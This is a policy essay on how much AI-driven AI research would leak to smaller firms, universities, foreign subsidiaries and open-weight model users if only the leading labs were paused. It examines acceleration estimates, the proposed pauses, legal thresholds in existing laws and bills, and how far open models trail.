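# Where AI-driven AI research would go if only the leading labs were paused

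## What a pause on the leading labs would stop, and what leakage means

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Only a few firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do this with the strongest models. During 2026, many of their employees, some of their executives and some members of Congress called for ways to slow or stop this work. Most of the proposals would bind only those few firms. Smaller companies, universities, hobbyists with downloadable models and developers abroad, above all in China, could continue, and they might take up some of the research that the leading labs gave up. This shift is called leakage, and the more of it there is, the less a partial pause achieves.

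### The acceleration loop and its inputs

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) starts from Good's prediction and reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. In the more modest present-day version, the acceleration loop, AI systems do part of the work of AI research, that work produces a better system, and the better system does the next round faster. The loop can run with people at every step or, in principle, with none, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement.

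Much of the work is routine. Toner and colleagues divide it between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. The engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI systems help most with the engineering. They also grade answers and filter training data on a massive scale. One lab employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

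AI-driven AI research needs capable models, research compute, skilled people and knowledge of what works. Staff at the leading labs often start using a new model before the public can, so they work with better assistants than outsiders can rent. Research compute is the computing power a lab uses for experiments, training and research agents rather than for serving customers. Without it, researchers can't test their ideas. Skilled people still choose which ideas get that compute. Knowledge of what works means knowing which data, algorithms and training procedures succeeded and which failed, and the labs guard it closely. When Anthropic let an outside group study its research in the autumn of 2026, it redacted most of the revealing evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that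 publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

Some of these inputs move more easily than others. A researcher can change employers within weeks and bring much know-how to the new job. A data centre stays where it is, though its owner can rent it to somebody else. An unreleased model stays inside the lab unless somebody steals it.

### How far the loop runs now

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that Claude, Anthropic's own model, was by then writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. These figures are hard to interpret because code is only one part of research, and an eightfold increase in it need not speed up progress by the same factor.

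METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released a better measure on 5 November. Its researchers spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. People remained in control and used the models mostly as assistants.

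The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate the models' abilities. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff claimed to be about twelve times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this. The think tank IFP, however, notes that as of August 2026 independent benchmarking by the research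 group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities.

As a rough estimate from METR's numbers, if AI assistance accounts for 80% of the rise in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9, the company would run at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. A rule that only took AI assistants away from Anthropic's researchers would then reduce the company's present speed by a bit over a third, while a full stop would reduce it to zero. This estimate assumes that the contributions add up, and it is only as reliable as the numbers behind it.

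It is unclear whether the loop will speed up further. METR saw no major bottleneck over the next twelve months but, Infobae reports, had no confidence in that conclusion. Among the workshop participants with strong views, some expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. In a pause, the leading labs would mostly give up ordinary progress if the plateau comes early, but otherwise they would give up a process that accelerates itself. Anyone outside those labs who had not got a copy of that process running would go without it too.

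### The pauses on the table

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, later more than 1,300, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, and thezvi also reads the letter as a request to prepare. IFP fairly complains that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

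The request includes the word "international" because its signers were worried about what outsiders would do. They wrote of the competitive pressure on every company and every country. Axios describes a fear among US labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China, whose open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, are closing the gap.

About a week after the letter came something more definite. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government to impose on American companies:

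- A full stop. Labs would have to spend 100% of their computing power on external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers. Nothing would remain for training or experiments. Labs might still stockpile training data for later, and their staff could still make existing models cheaper to run. The group regards this option as a stopgap.
- Compute floors. A lab might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. It would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with a few exceptions, so that a lab which disguised capability research as safety research would be handing it to its competitors.
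- An age limit. Labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. In the group's projections this allows faster progress than the compute floors while models are weaker and slower progress once they are stronger.
- A risk cap. Independent assessors with an employee's access would estimate the danger that each company's work creates, and the government would set a ceiling, for example a 1% existential risk per month. The group thinks this the best regime if done well. It also thinks it the easiest for a hostile or incompetent government to spoil, since so much rests on judgement.

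The inference floor shifts computing power from the labs' own research to their customers, some of whom build AI. The AI Futures Project recognized that a lab could have an outside firm generate training data and send it back, so it proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Those commitments would keep such data out of the labs' training, but they wouldn't stop a customer from using the extra capacity for its own AI research.

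Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much milder age limit on 30 November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a legal speed limit. Under his plan, labs would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly lost for words. Smaller-scale research inside Anthropic continues during the six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

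Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's law would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones. Research could therefore move to companies outside this law too. A wait of two or three months would probably give few people a reason to move, but a full stop of uncertain length would give them a much stronger reason.

No government appears to have ordered a pause on AI research by early December 2026. President Trump's June order set up a voluntary review of frontier models but gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The closest thing to a compulsory stop came under export controls, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). That affected the use of finished models, not the development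 of new ones. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI, but it was still a proposal at the end of November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the US government ordered a full stop at the leading labs, and a year later AI research elsewhere was flourishing. The flourishing alone would not show that the pause had leaked, though critics would say it had, and they might be right.

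Some of that research would have moved because of the pause. For example, an engineer who can no longer train models at a paused lab joins a start-up below the legal threshold, an investor backs a foreign developer instead of an American one, or a cloud company rents out chips that a paused lab no longer wants. This is leakage in the strict sense, because the work would not have happened where it did without the pause.

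Other research would have gone ahead anyway. Chinese companies and university groups had projects, staff and budgets before anyone proposed a pause. Their output limits what a pause on the leading labs can achieve, possibly by a lot, but the pause did not cause that output. Arguments that a pause would "let China win" usually rest on this continuing research. A trailing developer that keeps its old pace will catch up with a leader that has stopped, even if no research moves elsewhere.

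Pausing the leading labs would also slow some research elsewhere, because outsiders rely partly on the leaders' work. The AI Futures Project expects this effect in China in particular. With American labs paused, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use to train their own), and worse American algorithms and models to steal. How heavily Chinese progress depends on American progress is disputed.

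The distinction matters because a government would need different tools for each effect. Only wider coverage, and eventually an international agreement, would reach research that was going on abroad anyway. Narrower rules, such as limits on who may rent computing power, might hold back research that would otherwise move. The slowdown among outsiders depends on the leading labs keeping their methods secret, so a safety policy that requires publication could weaken it. The AI Futures Project favours requiring publication of all AI research under an international deal, but would limit the requirement to safety research if only the United States paused, in part because open publication would give American methods to Chinese developers.

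### The leakage rate

Climate economics has a standard way of dealing with this kind of problem. When one country taxes carbon, some factories cut production and competitors abroad may raise theirs. Economists call the result carbon leakage, and they divide the rise in emissions abroad that the tax caused by the fall in emissions at home. The same fraction works for research:

leakage rate = rise in outside research caused by the pause ÷ fall in research at the covered labs

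The covered labs are the developers that the pause binds. The rise is a net figure, equal to the research that moved out minus the outside research that slowed down because it had no leader to follow. It is measured against how the same year would have gone without a pause. Most of the difficulty lies in that comparison, because nobody can observe the year without the pause.

In an example with invented numbers and arbitrary units, the pause cuts the covered labs' research from 100 units to 20, since some work is still permitted. Outsiders did 40 units last year and would have done 50 this year without the pause. Because of the pause, they gain 20 units of displaced research and lose 8 because they lack new models and methods to copy.

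| | Last year | This year without a pause | This year with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered labs | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Outsiders | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| Total | 140 | 150 | 82 |

Outside research is 12 units higher than it would have been without the pause, and research at the covered labs is 80 units lower, so the leakage rate is 12 ÷ 80, or 15%. Comparing this year with last year would show outside research rising by 22 units and give a rate of 27.5%, but that includes growth that would have happened anyway. Counting only the displaced research would give 25%, because it leaves out the loss from having no leader to copy. If that loss were bigger than the gain from displaced research, the rate would be negative.

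A pause can have a low leakage rate and still leave most research running. In the example, total research falls by 68 units out of 150, or 45%. With no leakage, it would have fallen by 80 units, or 53%, and the outsiders' original 50 units would have continued anyway. The size of the outside sector before the pause can therefore matter more than the leakage.

Estimates of leakage also depend on whether they count people or research progress. When a team leaves a paused lab for a start-up, all of its people have moved, but they may make much less progress there because they have fewer chips and an older model to help them. Progress is the better unit for the acceleration loop, though it is much harder to measure than headcount or computing power.

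## Developers outside the rule: small firms, universities and foreign subsidiaries

A government that wants to pause the leading labs has to define them in law, and developers outside the definition may carry on. No existing law orders a pause, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already defined which AI developers are big enough to regulate, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would do so for the whole United States. A pause law would probably borrow one of these definitions, because legislators have already debated the wording and the companies know whether it covers them.

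The laws that set these lines mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, so exempting a small firm does little harm. In a pause, the same lines would determine which companies had to stop, so their exact position would matter far more.

### Where existing laws draw the line

The usual starting point is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.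 It must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its starting date. Illinois had approved a similar measure, SB 315, by June 2026. Unlike the other two, it requires developers to use outside evaluators.

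The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, at which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Basic duties, such as technical documentation, begin at 10^23 operations. The Act is in force, but it regulates models that companies put on the European market and exempts those developed solely for scientific research.

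The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues. It keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations for the basic category of frontier developer, then sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including affiliates. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers must retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously.

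| Law or bill | Training compute | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in a year, for the fuller duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Signed, starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for the heaviest duties, 10^23 for basic ones | None | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Bill |
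| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Bill |

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and appears to have gone no further by early December. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. It is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

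The bill's thresholds still matter, because a successor may copy them and because they could displace the state ones. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), one clause aims to override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them, even though that official is supposed to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better methods let a model trained with 10^25 operations match one that needs 10^26 today, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold.

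The bill's emergency orders come closest to a pause. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to name the developer and the models, so the Secretary could not use one to stop AI research in general. Nor could the Secretary issue one against a developer that had never started training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

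Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. If the government could only block releases, labs could still use unreleased models to speed up their own AI research.

### A thousand chips for a month

An example gives a sense of how much room there is below 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that came out in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds. A firm with 1,000 of these chips can therefore perform

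1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^24 operations in a month.

A firm running a thousand chips for a month would perform about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one. To reach 10^26, it would have to run the same chips for more than eight years or rent 100,000 of them for a month. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the thousand chips cost about $1.4 million a month. Renting them continuously for three years would cost a little over $50 million, about a twentieth of the spending that makes a developer "large" under the FRONTIER Act.

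A month of computing on this scale would not produce a leading model from scratch, but it can do a lot to an existing one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A model with 70 billion parameters could therefore train on roughly 2.4 trillion more tokens, enough to teach it a good deal about a specialist field or programming.

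Much of the recent progress has also come from post-training, the later stages of training, in which developers fine-tune a model on selected examples or let it practise tasks and reward its successes. These stages need less computing power than the first. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), cites industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is 1 to 2 × 10^24, and the thousand chips could perform the lower number in a month. The estimates are from 2025 and many observers expected the share to rise, so the post-training of today's best models is probably well beyond such a firm. Still, a developer that starts with somebody else's finished model skips the stage that uses the most computing power.

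The firm could also split the month's computing into a hundred experiments of 10^22 operations each. This use may matter more for the acceleration loop, because researchers test new training methods on small models before attempting a large run. No compute threshold in the laws above would cover that work.

When one developer builds on another's model, the law determines whether the first developer's computing power counts towards the second's total. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a lab can't stay below the threshold by treating each stage as a separate model. But California also defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". This most naturally means that a university group that downloads a very large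 model and adds 10^24 operations of its own does not become a frontier developer. The federal bill has no such phrase, so a court might have to settle the question.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for people who modify a covered model. CSIS puts it at 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost, while a California Assembly analysis, apparently of another version of the bill, gives 3 × 10^25 operations. Neither threshold would have covered the thousand-chip firm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered.

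### Counting models or counting companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to thresholds based on a model's training compute in general. They think a regulator should look at the company, for example at its yearly spending on AI research, and then at all its risky activities.

Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, which the company released in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. Many people had expected a much larger model, but OpenAI had instead trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did better than its rivals in mathematics and programming. A smaller version, o1-mini, also outdid many leading models in those subjects, and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training-compute threshold. Such models improve when they get more computing power while answering a question, and a threshold for training compute doesn't count that power.

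Deciding what belongs in the total is also hard. It is unclear whether to count the computing power labs use to generate training data with models, or the work they repeat when they restart a failed run from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a case that directly concerns the acceleration loop, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses the design to train a successor with too little compute to reach the threshold. The successor would not be covered, even though its abilities would derive from a covered model. Regulators could write a rule for such cases, but they would have to decide how much of the discovery was due to the model and how much to the people working with it, and then do the same for the next generation.

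The count is also difficult to check from outside. CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates, which showed only three models above 10^26 operations by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list is almost certainly incomplete, because labs seldom publish how much computing power they used. If it were complete, California's law would cover neither Anthropic nor Google. A regulator with access to the labs' records would have a more accurate count, but other companies and governments would have to trust it about who was above the threshold.

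The choice matters even more for a pause than for reporting. A rule against training models above 10^26 operations would stop a lab's largest runs but permit most of the experiments that lead up to them. The lab could continue AI-driven research at a smaller scale, as Anthropic is doing during its own six-week delay. A rule that applies to the company can stop all of this work, whatever the size of the models.

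Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a company-based rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors moved partway toward this approach. Their June 2026 draft set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By July they had lowered this threshold to $50 million and added a test of $1 billion in spending. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defends the spending test as a way to spare start-ups.

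The rules also differ on companies with plenty of money and nothing to sell. A hypothetical start-up might raise $2 billion and hire fifty researchers without having a product. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, the pause would bind it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would not become a large developer until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent. It would become an ordinary frontier developer when it started a run above 10^26 operations, and emergency orders could apply to it from then on. In California it would likewise have only the lighter duties. A revenue test makes sense for deciding who can afford an annual audit, but it is a poor test of who could continue the leading labs' research, because a firm devoted wholly to research may have no revenue for years.

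Company-based rules have gaps as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider whether a developer might divide its spending among several companies so that none exceeds the limit. Courts and regulators have long experience with such schemes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the worry that dangerous abilities could spread to many developers well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good solution for those developers. A company-based pause would have the same weakness, since it would restrain the largest firms well but leave a firm with a thousand chips as free as before.

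### Subsidiaries and rented chips abroad

A covered lab might have research offices in several countries, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the pause applies to the offices abroad. Google DeepMind, one of the leading labs, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

The existing laws deal with affiliates mainly to stop companies from looking smaller than they are. California adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, whether directly or through intermediaries. The federal bill does the same for revenue and spending. Neither explicitly adds up computing power across a corporate group, although a parent that directs a subsidiary's training run would struggle to argue that it had no part in the run.

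The emergency orders in the U.S. House of Representatives bill would go further. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and whoever takes over their business. It would also bind anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them in the suspended work. A lab under such an order could not hand the project to its London office or sell it to a friendly firm. However, the bill's definition of "affiliate" mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it omits a subsidiary that the lab owns directly. This looks like a drafting error, and California's wording would correct it.

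American statutes do not automatically apply abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce is not enough to extend a law to conduct in other countries. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer contains such a reference, so Congress would be wise to state expressly that a pause covers foreign subsidiaries. Enforcement should then be fairly straightforward, because the parent company is in the United States and can instruct its subsidiaries. Under the bill, each violation of an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day.

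The host government could still obstruct enforcement. It may want the jobs and the research, and it may resent American officials deciding what happens in its country's laboratories. Since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and a host government could pass a similar law to protect a local AI lab. If a subsidiary's managers broke away with local backing, the American parent would lose the control that enforcement depends on. The managers would take skilled people with them, but the parent could cut off their access to its newest models and to chips outside the country.

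Foreign companies that no American lab controls are largely beyond the reach of such a pause. Europe's approach gives some leverage over them, because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model on the European market, including Chinese and American firms. It gives no leverage over a company that keeps its model in its own country and uses it only for research, because that company offers nothing on the European market.

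The United States has instead tried to limit foreign developers by restricting their access to chips. Its export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can also use chips in a third country. American officials have alleged that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its open-weight model Kimi K3 on restricted chips in Thailand. Lau and colleagues report separate allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, helped to provide restricted chips to China. In November these allegations, and others about Nvidia's dealings, led members of both parties to push for stricter export controls in the annual defence bill.

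These allegations are unproven, and neither case would be leakage, since no pause caused it. They matter here because they concern a route that would already exist when a pause began. If paused American labs gave up rented capacity in Southeast Asia, foreign developers might take it. Export controls are poorly suited to preventing this because they mainly cover the sale and shipment of chips, and a customer who rents time on a chip from another country never takes possession of it.

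One possible answer is to require the operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers are. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have done this, which went well beyond anything that European negotiators considered. A Californian rule could not have covered a data centre in Thailand, but the federal government could make such checks a condition of exporting the chips. The cost would fall on cloud companies and honest customers everywhere. A university that shares its cluster with other institutions might also have to vet visiting researchers and keep records of their work.

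### Researchers and investors who start again

The law does little to keep researchers at a paused lab. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing researchers to take code, model parameters or confidential results, but they can still use their general skill and experience. In AI research, that includes a sense of which ideas are worth trying, which is among the things outsiders most lack.

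Investors have shown that they will pay a great deal for small groups of such people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company in 2024 and helped found Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build superintelligence without selling products along the way. Reuters reported that it raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees. A firm created to automate AI research could follow the same plan, and a pause on its largest competitors might well make investors more willing to fund it.

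A new company of this sort would start outside every threshold in the table, because it would have trained no frontier model and would have no revenue or record of spending. How soon the law covered it would depend on the trigger. Renting 100,000 H100s for a month costs about $144 million at the price assumed earlier, so the company could pass 10^26 operations long before its total spending reached $1 billion. If it ran only smaller experiments, the compute test would never cover it, and a spending test might cover it only after two or three years.

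The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not normally extend to firms that a suspended lab's former staff join or start, either. Former employees who start an independent firm are not affiliates of their old lab, and hiring them does not by itself make the firm the lab's successor. An order would reach them only if they took over part of the lab's business or worked with it on the suspended project. The bill does extend an order to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But this does not add to the people the order binds, so an unrelated start-up that trained such a model could apparently continue.

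California counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, and Steptoe warns that a start-up's affiliates may include its major investors. The statutory test is control, which most investors in a start-up don't have. If a large technology company did control a start-up, the company's revenue alone would put the start-up over the threshold. That would be sensible in a pause, since the start-up might otherwise do the large company's research.

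### Widening the rule, and who would pay for it

The obvious remedy is a lower compute threshold. According to estimates that CSIS cites, about fifteen models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, so lowering the American threshold to the European one would have raised the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. Most of those models come from well-funded developers, and few universities could afford to train one. A threshold of 10^24 operations would begin to cover firms with a thousand chips, and would also cover academic consortia and companies that adapt models for medicine or for languages that the big labs neglect.

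A small developer above the threshold has to hire a lawyer and perhaps an auditor under a reporting law, but under a pause it has to stop, and a start-up with a year's money in the bank might not survive that. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also recognised that these companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

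An exemption for universities would reduce the harm, but it would need careful limits. Europe can exempt scientific research because its law deals with products, but in a pause on AI research the same exemption would permit the work the pause is supposed to stop. A narrower exemption could let universities study and test existing models while barring large projects to make AI systems better at AI research. Someone would have to judge which projects those are, and many would be hard to classify.

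A Michigan bill, HB 4668, combines two tests. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing power for one model and more than $100 million for all their models in the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the bill was written with DeepSeek in mind, because the Chinese company's R1 model seemed remarkably cheap but followed hundreds of earlier experiments. A yearly total suits a pause better than a threshold for single models because it includes spending on experiments. It would exempt most universities and small companies, but their research would then continue during the pause.

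Alternatively, officials could add developers one at a time, as the European AI Office can do with models. California considered a much weaker version, in which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers to the legislature, and only the legislature could have extended the law to them. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only recommends each year whether to update the definitions, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A yearly review is slow if researchers can change jobs in weeks. Officials would keep up better if they could designate companies quickly, but small firms could not tell in advance whether they would be next, and investors might avoid the whole field. Some governments would accept those drawbacks, and others would regard the power as arbitrary.

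Counting affiliated companies as one developer would place little burden on genuinely small firms. A definition based on control, whether direct or indirect, that includes foreign subsidiaries would stop most attempts to avoid the rule by dividing up a lab on paper. It might inconvenience a university that owns a company jointly with a covered lab. This remedy should come first in a pause on the leading labs, since it closes a real gap and hardly affects anyone the pause was meant to spare.

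Rules on individuals would be the most intrusive. In June 2026, US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models barred access by people who were not US citizens, according to CSIS. A pause law could forbid former employees of covered labs to do certain research elsewhere for a time. That might slow the movement of know-how more than any threshold, but it would prevent people from practising their profession because of where they used to work. A rule based on nationality would be especially hard on universities, whose AI groups depend heavily on foreign students and staff.

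A government could instead make fewer people want to leave. The AI Futures Project proposed compute floors under which a lab would still devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research. Some researchers would accept that work and stay. Those who joined to build more capable models might not, and a pause with no announced end would give them little reason to wait.

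## What outsiders could do with open-weight and rented models

People who leave a paused lab to continue its research elsewhere lose access to its internal models. They could instead use an open-weight model on chips they own or rent, or a model that a paused lab still sells. Universities, hobbyists and existing small firms have the same options. How much of the acceleration loop any of these groups could keep going depends on how good the models are at AI research, which is harder to measure than their general ability.

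### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of the best open-weight model and that of the first closed model that did equally well. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute warns readers not to extend this result to other abilities.

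DeepSeek's published figures put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months. It used benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the WeirdML benchmark team, found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The team suspects that some developers train on the public questions, either deliberately or because they failed to filter them out. It also cautions that the lag may be overstated, because testers often rent open-weight models from hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

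AI research is more like the private tests, because nobody has published the answers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by much more on an unpublished test than on a public one. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was probably the best open-weight model at the time, and overall it matched a closed model from the previous December. On a public set of software repairs, it scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The three mathematics tests hardly distinguish the models, since every model CAISI compared scored at least 95%.

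Research also takes a long time, and open-weight models seem to do worse on longer tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on short hacking exercises and by almost seven on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a larger model released in July, got further in the same attack, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

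A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported corresponded to 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, while researchers at the leading labs often have newer ones.

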